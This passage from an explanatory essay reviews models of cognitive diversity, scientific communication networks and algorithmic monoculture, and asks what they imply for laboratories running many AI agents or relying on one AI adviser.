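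Other critics doubt that the model can show when diversity beats ability. Romaniega changes the assumptions, for example by removing the clones, and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that Hong and Page's models are inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* concedes that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases, but defends the "baton-passing" it describes.

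Baton-passing, in which one searcher continues from where others are stuck, seems to be the part worth keeping. A newcomer's value to a group depends on where the others are stuck, so testing the newcomer alone can't measure it. Romaniega objects that a searcher who can make progress where others can't is more able in that respect. That is true, but a laboratory that chooses its models by their average scores could still overlook that ability.

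### Why some should work on the less promising approach

Hong and Page's searchers differ from the start, but a community may also need to decide how to divide its members among approaches that everyone already knows. The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised this problem in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), he argued that if all scientists have the same purely scientific motives, they may all pursue whichever approach looks most promising at first and leave the alternatives unexplored, even though each scientist's choice is sensible.

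Suppose ten scientists can choose between approaches A and B, exactly one of which can work. There is a 70% chance that it is A. Each scientist who works on the right approach has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem. If all ten choose A, the group succeeds 68% of the time. If six choose A and four choose B, it succeeds 85% of the time, which is the best any split can achieve. A tenth scientist on A adds very little, because if A can work, one of the other nine will probably solve the problem anyway.

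Kitcher suggested that a desire for fame or fortune could help. Suppose the scientists in this example care only about credit, which goes to one person, and everyone who solves the problem is equally likely to get it. If all ten work on A, each has a 6.8% chance of the credit. Anyone who switches to B has a 9% chance, even though B is less likely to work, because nobody else is working on it. A second scientist also gains by switching, but a third would not. With eight on A and two on B, the community succeeds 81% of the time, which is close to the best possible result.

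Michael Strevens took this further in 2003 with an account of the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Strevens argued that because a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, the rule is well suited to dividing scientists efficiently among research programmes.

Credit can also divide scientists badly between approaches. In the example it leaves too few people on B, and with other numbers it could send too many to a hopeless approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that credit may go to the best-connected scientists instead of the first, and that competition for it may lower the quality of research. Copying can cause crowding too. In the simulations in *Better than best* (Wu 2024), groups whose members always adopted the best solution they knew of could do worse than groups whose members chose at random among the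 solutions better than their own.

Copies of one AI model that see the same evidence are likely to choose the same approach if left to decide for themselves. A laboratory can spread them out without offering credit by assigning four of every ten to B. But someone must first estimate B's chances, and if the model wrongly puts them at 1% instead of 30%, the same calculation assigns all ten agents to A. The laboratory also can't assign agents to an approach that nobody has thought of.

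### The case for many AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that developers who hope for major scientific breakthroughs should build communities of different agents instead of one supremely capable model. They expect such communities to search more widely, as in Hong and Page's model, and to be slower to settle on a misleading early result, a danger that the philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled in human science. Some agents could also work on unlikely ideas while others stayed close to the evidence. Singer and Garzino Demo see this pattern in the invention of the aeroplane, where the Wright brothers could pursue an unlikely idea because other researchers were more cautious.

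They describe three sources of difference between agents:

- Random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely words more common, so identical copies can produce different answers.
- Perspective. A prompt can tell one copy to analyse a social crisis as a neoclassical economist and another to do so as a political theorist.
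- Constitution. The agents can be different models, with different training data or a different architecture (the basic design of the network).

A laboratory can get the first two from a single model. Singer and Garzino Demo expect differences in constitution to go deepest and to be the most likely to keep agents from making the same errors. Many large models already contain parts called experts, each of which handles some of the input, but Singer and Garzino Demo don't count these as different agents, because the parts learn together towards one objective and share blind spots.

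Their paper claims that prompted perspectives can bring the benefits of diversity without a second underlying model, but it also warns against relying on a model to criticise its own reasoning, because a critic built from the same model will usually have the same gaps in its knowledge. Both points can hold if the first is about searching for ideas and the second is about checking them. The economist's prompt may lead a model to an idea it would otherwise have missed. But if its training data was wrong about some chemical reaction, the model will probably be wrong about it in either role.

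### How far the human results carry over

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that these mechanisms aren't specific to humans, because the benefits come from the structure of difficult problems. The mathematics supports this, since Hong and Page's searchers were programs. Singer and Garzino Demo also think that AI agents avoid many of the drawbacks of human diversity, such as friction between colleagues who disagree. But the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and AI research meets some of them much better than others.

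AI models are easy to copy, but the copies don't behave identically, because their outputs are randomly sampled. If a copy has a 1% chance of getting past an obstacle on each attempt, 300 independent attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance is one in 10,000, the same odds require about 30,000 attempts, which may be affordable when each costs little. More copies therefore help unless the model has no chance of getting past the obstacle. How much copies vary depends on the model and the task. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had independent judges compare the answers of three copies of Claude Opus, and all 756 comparisons were ties. The judges may have missed small differences, but a laboratory that can't tell the answers apart can't benefit from their variety.

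The relay also requires its members to recognise an improvement. When Claude agents try to make training code faster, they can do this by timing the code and running correctness checks. Adding an agent from another family, even a weak one, can then only help, apart from the computing time it uses. Choosing a research direction is harder because there is no such measurement. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that real scientists with the same evidence may disagree about how good each approach is, although models of scientific problem-solving usually assume they agree.

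Maryanskyy and colleagues work out how good the selection has to be. Let B be the average quality of the best model's answers, M the average quality of all the answers from a mixed team, and O the average quality of the team's best answer to each question. A selector scores 0 if it does no better than picking at random and 1 if it always picks the best answer. If copies of the best model all give equally good answers, and M is below B and O above it, the mixed team wins only when the selector's score is higher than

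(B − M) / (O − M).

If B is 75, M is 65 and O is 85, the selector must score above 0.5. A weaker team raises this threshold unless its best answers improve enough to compensate. In their own experiment, a mixed team did much better than copies of one model when an AI judge picked the answers, but win rates fell by more than half when the scoring was done by judges not involved in the picking.

The searchers in Hong and Page's simulation were almost equally able, and their success did not transfer to new problems. AI models can differ far more in ability, and a good general-purpose model is useful because its skills transfer between tasks. In Grim and colleagues' simulations, the group of the best tends to do better on problems where skill transfers, but a wide enough range of possible methods restores the advantage of diversity. Nobody knows how to measure the smoothness of AI research or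 count its possible methods, so a laboratory can't use these simulations to decide whether to replace some copies of its best model with weaker models from elsewhere.

The most doubtful assumption is that at every inferior solution, some member of the pool can make progress. Different models sometimes have different weaknesses. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), a team of three copies of GPT-4o scored zero on at least one of nine optimisation problems, and so did a team of three copies of Gemini. A team of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude did not score zero on any of them. But a mixed team still gets stuck at any solution that none of its members can improve, and models from different companies may get stuck at many of the same solutions if they learned from much the same public text.

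## How communication between researchers affects what they get wrong

In Hong and Page's relay, each searcher passes the best solution so far to the next, so communication never makes the solution worse. But researchers also tell one another about disappointing results, and a few of these can persuade a whole community to abandon an approach that would have worked. Nobody then produces the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

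### Zollman's model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of this kind of learning in 1998, and Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his example, a group of medical researchers can use either of two treatments for a disease. They know that the old one works half the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and they don't know which.

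Each researcher starts with a random belief, a probability between 0 and 1 that the new treatment is better. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Each researcher picks the treatment that currently looks better, so only those with a belief above 0.5 try the new one.
2. They give it to a batch of patients and count the successes.
3. They see their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
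4. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

A researcher applies Bayes' rule here by multiplying the odds that the new treatment is better (the probability that it is better divided by the probability that it is worse) by how many times more likely the results would be if the treatment were better than if it were worse. Results from the old treatment change nobody's belief, because everyone already knows its success rate.

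In these simulations, the new treatment is always better. A run ends in success if everyone becomes more than 99.99% sure of this, and in failure if everyone uses the old treatment, because no new evidence can then arrive. If the old treatment were better, the community would always settle on it eventually, so the only lasting mistake this kind of community can make is to settle on the old treatment when the new one is better.

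Zollman compared three networks. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one member of the ring also exchanges results with everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results.

### How bad luck can eliminate the better treatment

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who initially assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better. C and D try it. The treatment is better, but both get an unfavourable result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

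In a complete network, everyone sees both results and multiplies their odds by 4/9. D was the most optimistic, but D's odds fall from 1.94 (0.66/0.34) to 0.86, a belief of 0.46. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again. Each result had a 40% chance of being unfavourable, so both are unfavourable 16% of the time, and the community then abandons the better treatment in the first round even though nobody reasoned badly. If D had not heard about C's result, D's belief would have been 0.56, and D would have continued testing.

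If the four sit in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, then C and D are not neighbours.

| Researcher | Starting belief | After round one, complete network | After round one, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D keeps testing. One more unfavourable result would make D stop too, but the next result has a 60% chance of being favourable. After three favourable results in a row, B, who sees D's results, would also try the new treatment, and C would then learn about it from B. Across all possible results in the first two rounds, everyone in the complete network abandons the better treatment about 25% of the time, compared with about 7% in this ring.

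However, this depends on where C and D sit in the ring. If they were neighbours, each would see the other's unfavourable result, and the group would abandon the treatment in the first round, as the complete network does.

### Speed and reliability

Zollman ran larger simulations, with up to about a dozen researchers, 10,000 times for each network at each size. Researchers in the ring found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. Among the runs that succeeded, the complete network was fastest and the ring slowest. A sparse network, one with few links, slows the spread of both misleading and accurate results.

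Bala and Goyal had found something similar in a model of an infinitely long line of researchers. If each researcher sees only the nearest neighbours' results, then under mild assumptions the community always finds the better option. If everyone also sees the results of a small "royal family", the community can fail to find it, because any results that mislead the family by chance reach everyone at once. An AI adviser that every researcher consults might be in a similar position.

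The complete network has no centre and did worse than the wheel, so having a central member is not the main problem. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. The best predictor of reliability was density, the share of possible links that a network has, and sparser networks did better. How unevenly the links were distributed made no measurable difference. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two.

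Zollman then looked at how researchers in six-person networks come to stop testing a treatment. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

The result offers another answer to Kitcher's question of how a community can keep some people on a less popular approach. Zollman's researchers have seen different evidence, so they divide the work even if each chooses the approach that looks best to them and none of them wants fame.

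### Differences that should not last forever

In 2010 Zollman extended the model to two treatments whose success rates are both unknown. A researcher's initial belief about each treatment now works like a record of earlier patients. One batch of new results outweighs a record of only a few patients, but if the record covers thousands, the researcher's belief changes slowly.

The ring again did best and the complete network worst when researchers started with weak beliefs, but the order reversed when their initial beliefs were very strong. Stubborn researchers kept testing their favourite treatment whatever they heard, so those in the complete network no longer abandoned good treatments too early, and wide communication helped them agree in the end. But stubborn researchers in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure. Either poor communication or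 stubbornness can keep researchers from abandoning a good approach too early, but the two together can prevent agreement.

Zollman argues that a research community needs "transient diversity", in which researchers pursue different approaches long enough to recognise the better one and then agree on it.

Distrust can make the differences permanent. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed the model so that researchers treat evidence as less certain when it comes from people whose beliefs are far from their own. Everyone still shares results honestly and wants the better option, but the community can split into camps that no longer persuade each other. Its beliefs are also typically less accurate. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics, in which each side discounts the other's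 studies.

A wish to fit in can also do harm. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave researchers a small reward for each neighbour who made the same choice and a penalty for each who didn't. This pressure to conform generally made communities less likely to reach an accurate consensus. A researcher might know that a new treatment was better but not use it, so the neighbours never saw the results that would have persuaded them.

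### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's main historical example is the cause of stomach ulcers. By the early twentieth century, some doctors blamed excess acid and others suspected bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. According to the usual account, this one study led researchers to drop the bacterial hypothesis for decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of ulcers.

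The story fits the model closely. Palmer reported his result honestly, but it was misleading. It became widely known and discouraged the research that would have exposed the error. Zollman suggested in 2010 that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or believed it.

But the hypothesis seems to have faded before Palmer published. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145.

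Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. An operation that reduced stomach acid worked well. Many doctors also thought that stress caused ulcers, particularly when cases rose among soldiers in the Second World War. Readers could have spotted Palmer's mistake, because a paper that Palmer cited had warned about the staining method.

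The search covered only English-language papers in one database, which had indexed many of them automatically, so it may have missed some work on bacteria. It is still much better evidence about the state of the field in 1953 than the recollections the usual account relied on. A single widely read study probably didn't cause the abandonment.

This leaves Zollman's model without its best historical example. A replacement would have to be a better theory that scientists pursued and then dropped mainly because misleading results had spread widely. Radomski and colleagues think such cases may be hard to find. Scientists usually remain divided over a disputed theory rather than all dropping it, and a widely read error reaches more people who might notice it. Zollman's model leaves out this benefit of communication because its researchers never check one another's methods.

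### How hard the problem has to be

The benefit of sparse networks also depends on the numbers used in the simulation. In the standard version, the new treatment works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, and each researcher treats 1,000 patients per round. The new treatment succeeds fewer than 500 times in about 46% of these batches, so misleading results are almost as common as accurate ones. Even a batch with the expected 501 successes raises the odds that the new treatment is better by less than 1%.

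*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other values. With ten researchers and a success rate of 51%, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable than the complete network. At 52.5% or above, there was no difference. This is unsurprising because, at 52.5%, only about 5% of batches show fewer than 500 successes, and a typical batch raises the odds about 150-fold.

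They found that sparse communication helps most under three conditions:

- The options are almost equally good.
- There are few researchers.
- Each researcher collects little data before sharing it.

All three make it easier for a short run of bad luck to mislead everyone.

With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network to be more reliable than the ring in Zollman's original model, but in most cases they tried, the slower ring had no detectable advantage in reliability.

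A quicker way to prevent early abandonment is for researchers to sometimes try the option that looks worse, as they do in a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016). Rosenstock and colleagues report that in groups of eight, the ring did better when researchers did this 5% of the time, and the complete network did better when they did it 35% of the time. If enough people keep testing an unpopular option, the group can share everything without abandoning that option. The advantage of either network again shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

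This last remedy should suit an AI laboratory, which can instruct some of its agents to keep testing. The nine Claude agents in Anthropic's trial on supervising stronger models shared their findings through a common forum, so they were a small group in a nearly complete network. But they also had a score for every attempt, and agents with scores should quickly notice if one method closes far more of the gap than another. The danger is greater in research where methods differ only slightly in how well they work and each experiment is too expensive to repeat often.

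### What researchers tell one another

Communication does harm in some models of science and helps in others. Assaad argues in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025) that the results differ because the models define communication differently. Researchers might share their raw evidence, which everyone then interprets for themselves. They might reveal how confident they are and average their beliefs. Or they might give only a verdict, such as "I believe the hypothesis", which others count as evidence.

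To compare these methods, Assaad simulated groups of ten researchers investigating a true hypothesis over 100 rounds. All the groups received the same evidence, and one group didn't communicate at all. When researchers interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing it worked best, followed by averaging and then not communicating.

Sharing verdicts worked worst, and it was the only form of communication that led whole groups to agree on the wrong answer. A few unlucky early results cause some researchers to say no. Their neighbours treat each no as another piece of evidence and start to say no too. A researcher with eight neighbours hears eight verdicts for every result of their own, so the verdicts can outweigh good evidence that arrives later.

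The order changed when researchers were biased, so that some read every result as a little too favourable to the hypothesis and others as not favourable enough. If the evidence was also weak, averaging worked best, and sharing evidence could be worse than not communicating at all, because the biased researchers moved faster towards their mistaken conclusions. Averaging helps here because biases in different directions partly cancel out, but a bias shared by copies of one AI model would not.

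Assaad's researchers also receive new evidence every round whatever they believe, whereas Zollman's receive evidence about the new treatment only while someone is using it. Assaad's model therefore lacks the trap in Zollman's, and the two results on shared evidence are compatible. Sharing evidence is fairly safe if testing continues whatever people believe, but risky if they decide what to test next based on what they have just heard.

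AI agents often pass on short summaries of long sessions, so it matters whether they share their evidence or only their verdicts. If an agent writes only that a method failed, others can't tell whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake in its code.

Two papers from 2026 study other things researchers share. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) is about copying theories. In 2,301 simulations, researchers each collect data about an artificial world and fit a small neural network to the data as their theory. They exchange data and copy parts of one another's theories. The simulated researchers can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have, but Louis and Dubova can also test it against the artificial world itself.

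The simulated researchers consistently overestimated their own theories. When they preferred to copy theories that seemed successful, they eliminated poor explanations efficiently but explored fewer alternatives and missed better ones. The gap between apparent and actual success also widened, especially in more complex worlds. When researchers chose their copying habits to maximise apparent success, their actual success fell. Zollman's researchers go wrong because they get unlucky results from an option they can measure fairly, whereas in this simulation the measure itself is misleading. That is closer to the situation in a laboratory whose agents all copy whatever a judge model scores highly.

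*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates researchers who can hold two theories at once. Its example is the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or combine with oxygen. Eight researchers observe how much gas a burning substance takes up, and eight observe whether it gains or loses mass. When the researchers share only what each theory predicts, the gas observers favour phlogiston and the mass observers favour oxygen. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups come to favour oxygen.

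In this case, sharing a judgement about the theories corrected an error that exchanging predictions left in place. This doesn't contradict Assaad's warning about verdicts, because the researchers in Hallgren and colleagues' paper share degrees of support built up from evidence rather than a bare yes or no, and the group with the more telling observations is right in the example. If that group had been wrong, sharing its judgement could have spread the mistake.

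### What happens with people

Other models and experiments study groups that search for a good solution instead of estimating a success rate. David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated 100 agents working on an NK landscape, a problem with N yes-or-no choices in which the value of each choice depends on K others. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better than it was, and otherwise tried changing one of its own choices. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but groups in which information spread slowly eventually found better solutions, because their members didn't all copy the same early success.

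In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers and showed them their own scores and their neighbours'. Members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when another answer was just as good.

But Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite of Lazer and Friedman's result. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the places with the highest payoffs. Every player had three neighbours, but information could cross some networks faster than others. Groups did better than people searching alone, since good solutions could spread. Groups with faster networks also did better than those with slower ones, even though Mason and Watts had designed the problem with features thought to favour slow networks.

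One reason may be that people don't copy as automatically as Lazer and Friedman's agents. Mason and Watts found that whether players explored or used a known solution depended on the network, on strategic considerations and on how much better the best solution was than the others. The problems also differed, in that you can often find a better place on a two-dimensional map by looking near a good one, while on an NK landscape changing one choice can alter the value of several others.

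Later experiments had mixed results. In all 16 competitions on statistical modelling problems, groups with slower networks found better solutions than groups with faster ones. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, much like the agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. In another experiment with 16-person groups, tightly knit clusters of neighbours gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. The effect of a network therefore seems to depend on the task and on how people copy, and a laboratory can't assume that AI agents will behave like the people in either experiment.

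### Drug and gene claims

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 claims from 3,363 published articles. Each claim was that a certain drug increases or decreases the activity of a certain gene. They compared each claim with a large set of automated experiments that had measured gene activity in cells exposed to many different compounds, and counted it as replicated if the effect in these experiments went in the same direction.

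Claims from a single paper replicated 19% more often than expected by chance, and claims from several papers 45.5% more often, although the second estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 22% to 74%). Repeated findings are therefore somewhat more trustworthy, but how much more depends on who repeated them.

Danchev and colleagues analysed 2,493 claims, each with at least two published findings, from 1,282 articles. Claims from decentralised communities, with more independent teams and more varied methods, were more likely to replicate than claims from centralised communities, in which the same authors contributed to many of the articles and teams used similar methods.

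This fits the idea that a second paper adds little if it comes from the same people using the same technique. It is weaker evidence for Zollman's explanation, because members of centralised communities probably communicate more, but they also share authors, methods and perhaps assumptions, and any of these could make them repeat an error. A laboratory that separated its agents but gave them all the same model and tools would change only the communication.

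### What sparse communication cannot create

The researchers in Zollman's model start with randomly chosen beliefs, so in a group of ten, some will almost always favour the new treatment and others the old. A sparse network keeps these differences from disappearing too soon. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions may start with nearly the same belief, which would leave fewer differences for a sparse network to preserve.

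Suppose four copies each start with a belief of 0.55 that the new treatment is better, and each result has a 60% chance of being favourable, as in the earlier example. All four test the new treatment. If they share everything, they abandon it after one round if at least three of the four results are unfavourable, which happens about 18% of the time. If they don't communicate, they all abandon it only if all four results are unfavourable, which happens about 3% of the time. Identical copies can get different results by chance, and if they don't share those results, they can continue to hold different beliefs.

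Now suppose they all start at 0.45. None of them tests the new treatment, so they never get any evidence about it, however much they share. To learn about the treatment, the laboratory has to order at least one copy to test it despite that copy's own judgement, or bring in a researcher who already thinks it is worth testing.

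## What happens when every researcher takes advice from the same AI

Researchers who all ask the same adviser what to do next can become alike without exchanging any results. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group can make worse decisions when everyone relies on one algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each member's own judgement and no member would gain by being the only one to stop using it.

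### How a better adviser can make a group worse

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same set of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks the same candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table shows the chance that each firm hires the excellent candidate.

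| Who ranks the candidates | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Algorithm for firm 1, recruiter for firm 2 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Algorithm for both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both end up worse off than if they had both kept their recruiters. The loss comes from cases where the algorithm's first choice is poor. Its second choice is then the excellent candidate only half the time, whereas an independent recruiter would pick that candidate 70% of the time.

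Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

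To see why, suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as a recruiter and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiter, whose opinion is independent. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better by using it too. Somewhere in between, the firm does equally well either way. But a firm with a recruiter would do better still if its rival also had one, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor. So at that point, both firms would do better with their own recruiters than they do sharing the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, yet both are still worse off than before it existed.

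The loss is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and candidates worth between 0 and 1, the average hire is worth about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, total quality falls by about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under some others a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

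Research teams are in a similar position when they choose experiments from the same AI-ranked list and want to avoid duplicating one another's work. If the AI wrongly ranks a good idea near the bottom, no team that follows the list will try it soon. But the hiring model covers only a single choice, while a research team can revise its approach many times and learn from other teams.

### A landscape of linked choices

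The NK landscape that Lazer and Friedman used to study copying, with its N yes-or-no choices, can represent this longer search. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the value of a research strategy is the average:

value = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N) / N.

The contribution φᵢ of choice i depends on that choice and on K others. If K is 0, a team can settle each choice separately and combine the answers. If K is 9, each choice has 1,024 possible contributions, one for each combination of that choice and the nine others, so a change that helps one strategy may harm another.

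A team can then get stuck at a local peak. Suppose its old method and old data together have a value of 0.6. Changing only the method lowers the value to 0.4, and changing only the data lowers it to 0.5, but changing both raises it to 0.9. A team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6. It can escape if a colleague has already found the better combination.

### Uniform advice

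*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, a study by Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin on the philosophy repository PhilArchive, adds an AI adviser to this kind of search. Its running example is finding a drug for a neglected disease. Each of 100 researchers faces 20 choices, which makes just over a million possible strategies. The AI can advise on ten "computational" choices, such as how to predict a molecule's properties, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve a community in a clinical trial. Everyone starts with a random strategy and has the expertise to change only some of the choices without help (ten in the main results).

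In each round, a researcher does one of three things:

- Copy. With a 10% chance, the researcher looks at the strategies of neighbours in a random network and adopts the best one if it is an improvement.
- Ask the AI. The researcher receives a recommendation for the computational choices and adopts it if it is an improvement.
- Explore. The researcher changes one choice at random within their own expertise and keeps the change if it is an improvement.

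Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often researchers asked the AI, from 12.5% to 87.5% of the rounds in which they didn't copy. The simplest AI gives uniform advice. It recommends the ten computational choices of the community's best-performing researcher to everyone, whatever their other ten choices are.

They also varied the problem's modularity, which is the share of dependencies that stay within its computational or non-computational half, counting each choice's dependence on itself. At a modularity of 1, researchers could solve the halves separately, while at 0.6, 40% of dependencies cross between the halves.

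Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average compared with communities without AI. Diversity is the average share of choices on which two researchers differ, summed over the whole run. When a problem's modularity was 0.8 or more, low to moderate use of the AI led to better final strategies. At 0.7 or less, the advice brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use did harm. Diversity fell more in the more modular problems, where the advice could help, than in the less modular ones. A drop in diversity is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a community may also become uniform because it has found something good.

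Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways uniform advice does harm. When the advice is easy to adopt, everyone copies the computational choices of whoever is ahead, and the community converges too early on a local peak. Zollman found the same trade of speed for reliability in well-connected networks. When the problem is entangled, researchers waste rounds on advice that doesn't fit. The leader's computational choices work well with the leader's other choices but not with their own, so they reject the advice and lose a chance to explore. This leaves fewer new strategies for anyone to copy.

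Skilled communities have more to lose from uniform advice. In fully modular problems, it raised performance by more than 20% in the first tenth of the run, whether researchers had the expertise to change five choices on their own or 15. By the end, communities with expertise in five choices often kept a small gain, but those with expertise in 15 often did worse than they would have without AI. A laboratory that tried an AI adviser briefly could therefore see only the benefit.

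### Randomised and personalised advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. A randomised adviser recommends the computational choices of a random member of the top 10% instead of always the leader's. A personalised adviser recommends the single computational change that would most improve the researcher's own strategy.

| Advice | Problem splits cleanly | Problem is entangled | Diversity |
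|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps at low to moderate use | Little benefit, harm at high use | Falls |
| Randomised | Helps even at high use | Little benefit, harm at high use | Falls |
| Personalised | Helps, but slightly less than randomised | Helps | Stays level or rises slightly at low use |

Randomising the advice prevents everyone from copying the same leader, but in an entangled problem each researcher still gets advice that doesn't fit their strategy. Personalised advice fits each researcher's strategy and sends researchers with different strategies in different directions.

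The AI adviser's weakness in cleanly split problems has two likely causes. First, it always recommends the change with the biggest immediate gain, which leads researchers to the nearest peak. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better. Second, researchers spend rounds on the half of the problem that the AI can advise on while the other half still needs work. Communities gained more from personalised advice when their members' own expertise lay mostly in the choices that the AI could not advise on.

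Another option is to give the AI adviser to only some researchers. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation in which an AI advised on four of 20 choices. In some of the simulated communities, half the members had no access to it. When researchers often asked the AI instead of copying colleagues, the mixed community did better than every other, including one in which everybody had personalised advice. When they often asked it instead of exploring, universal personalised advice did best, with the mixed community close behind. In a mixed community, good solutions can spread from members with AI to those without, who also search on their own.

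### What the simulations leave out

The most important simplification is that simulated researchers always know how good a strategy is, so they lose only a round to bad advice before rejecting it. Real researchers may lack the expertise to judge a recommendation, especially in the areas where they most want help, and they may build on a bad one for years. The simulations therefore model a narrower search but leave out AI mistakes that users fail to notice. They apply better to work that has a reliable test than to work whose results are hard to judge.

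The personalised adviser also has access to a researcher's complete strategy and the exact value of every possible change, which no real adviser has. When Fazelpour and colleagues made it recommend a random change some of the time, it did slightly worse, but the overall pattern remained.

The uniform adviser may be less useful than a real language model, because it only passes on what someone in the community has already found, while a language model can also suggest ideas from its training data. This could widen the search, although if everyone in the community asked the same model, they might all hear the same few ideas.

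### Whether scientists are studying fewer topics

Studies of published papers offer some evidence about real communities, but their results conflict. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since published in *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them as using AI. Hao and colleagues then represented papers as points in a space, with similar subjects close together, and measured the diameter of the region that a sample covered.

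The region for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for other papers overall, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. As in the hiring example, what is good for each scientist may not be good for the group. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happens mainly because AI use is concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

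The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Some of the difference may also come from wording, since papers that use similar AI methods describe them in similar terms. Most of the period studied came before large language models, and the AI was mainly a tool for analysing data, such as a neural network trained to classify images. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about scientists who all ask one model what to work on.

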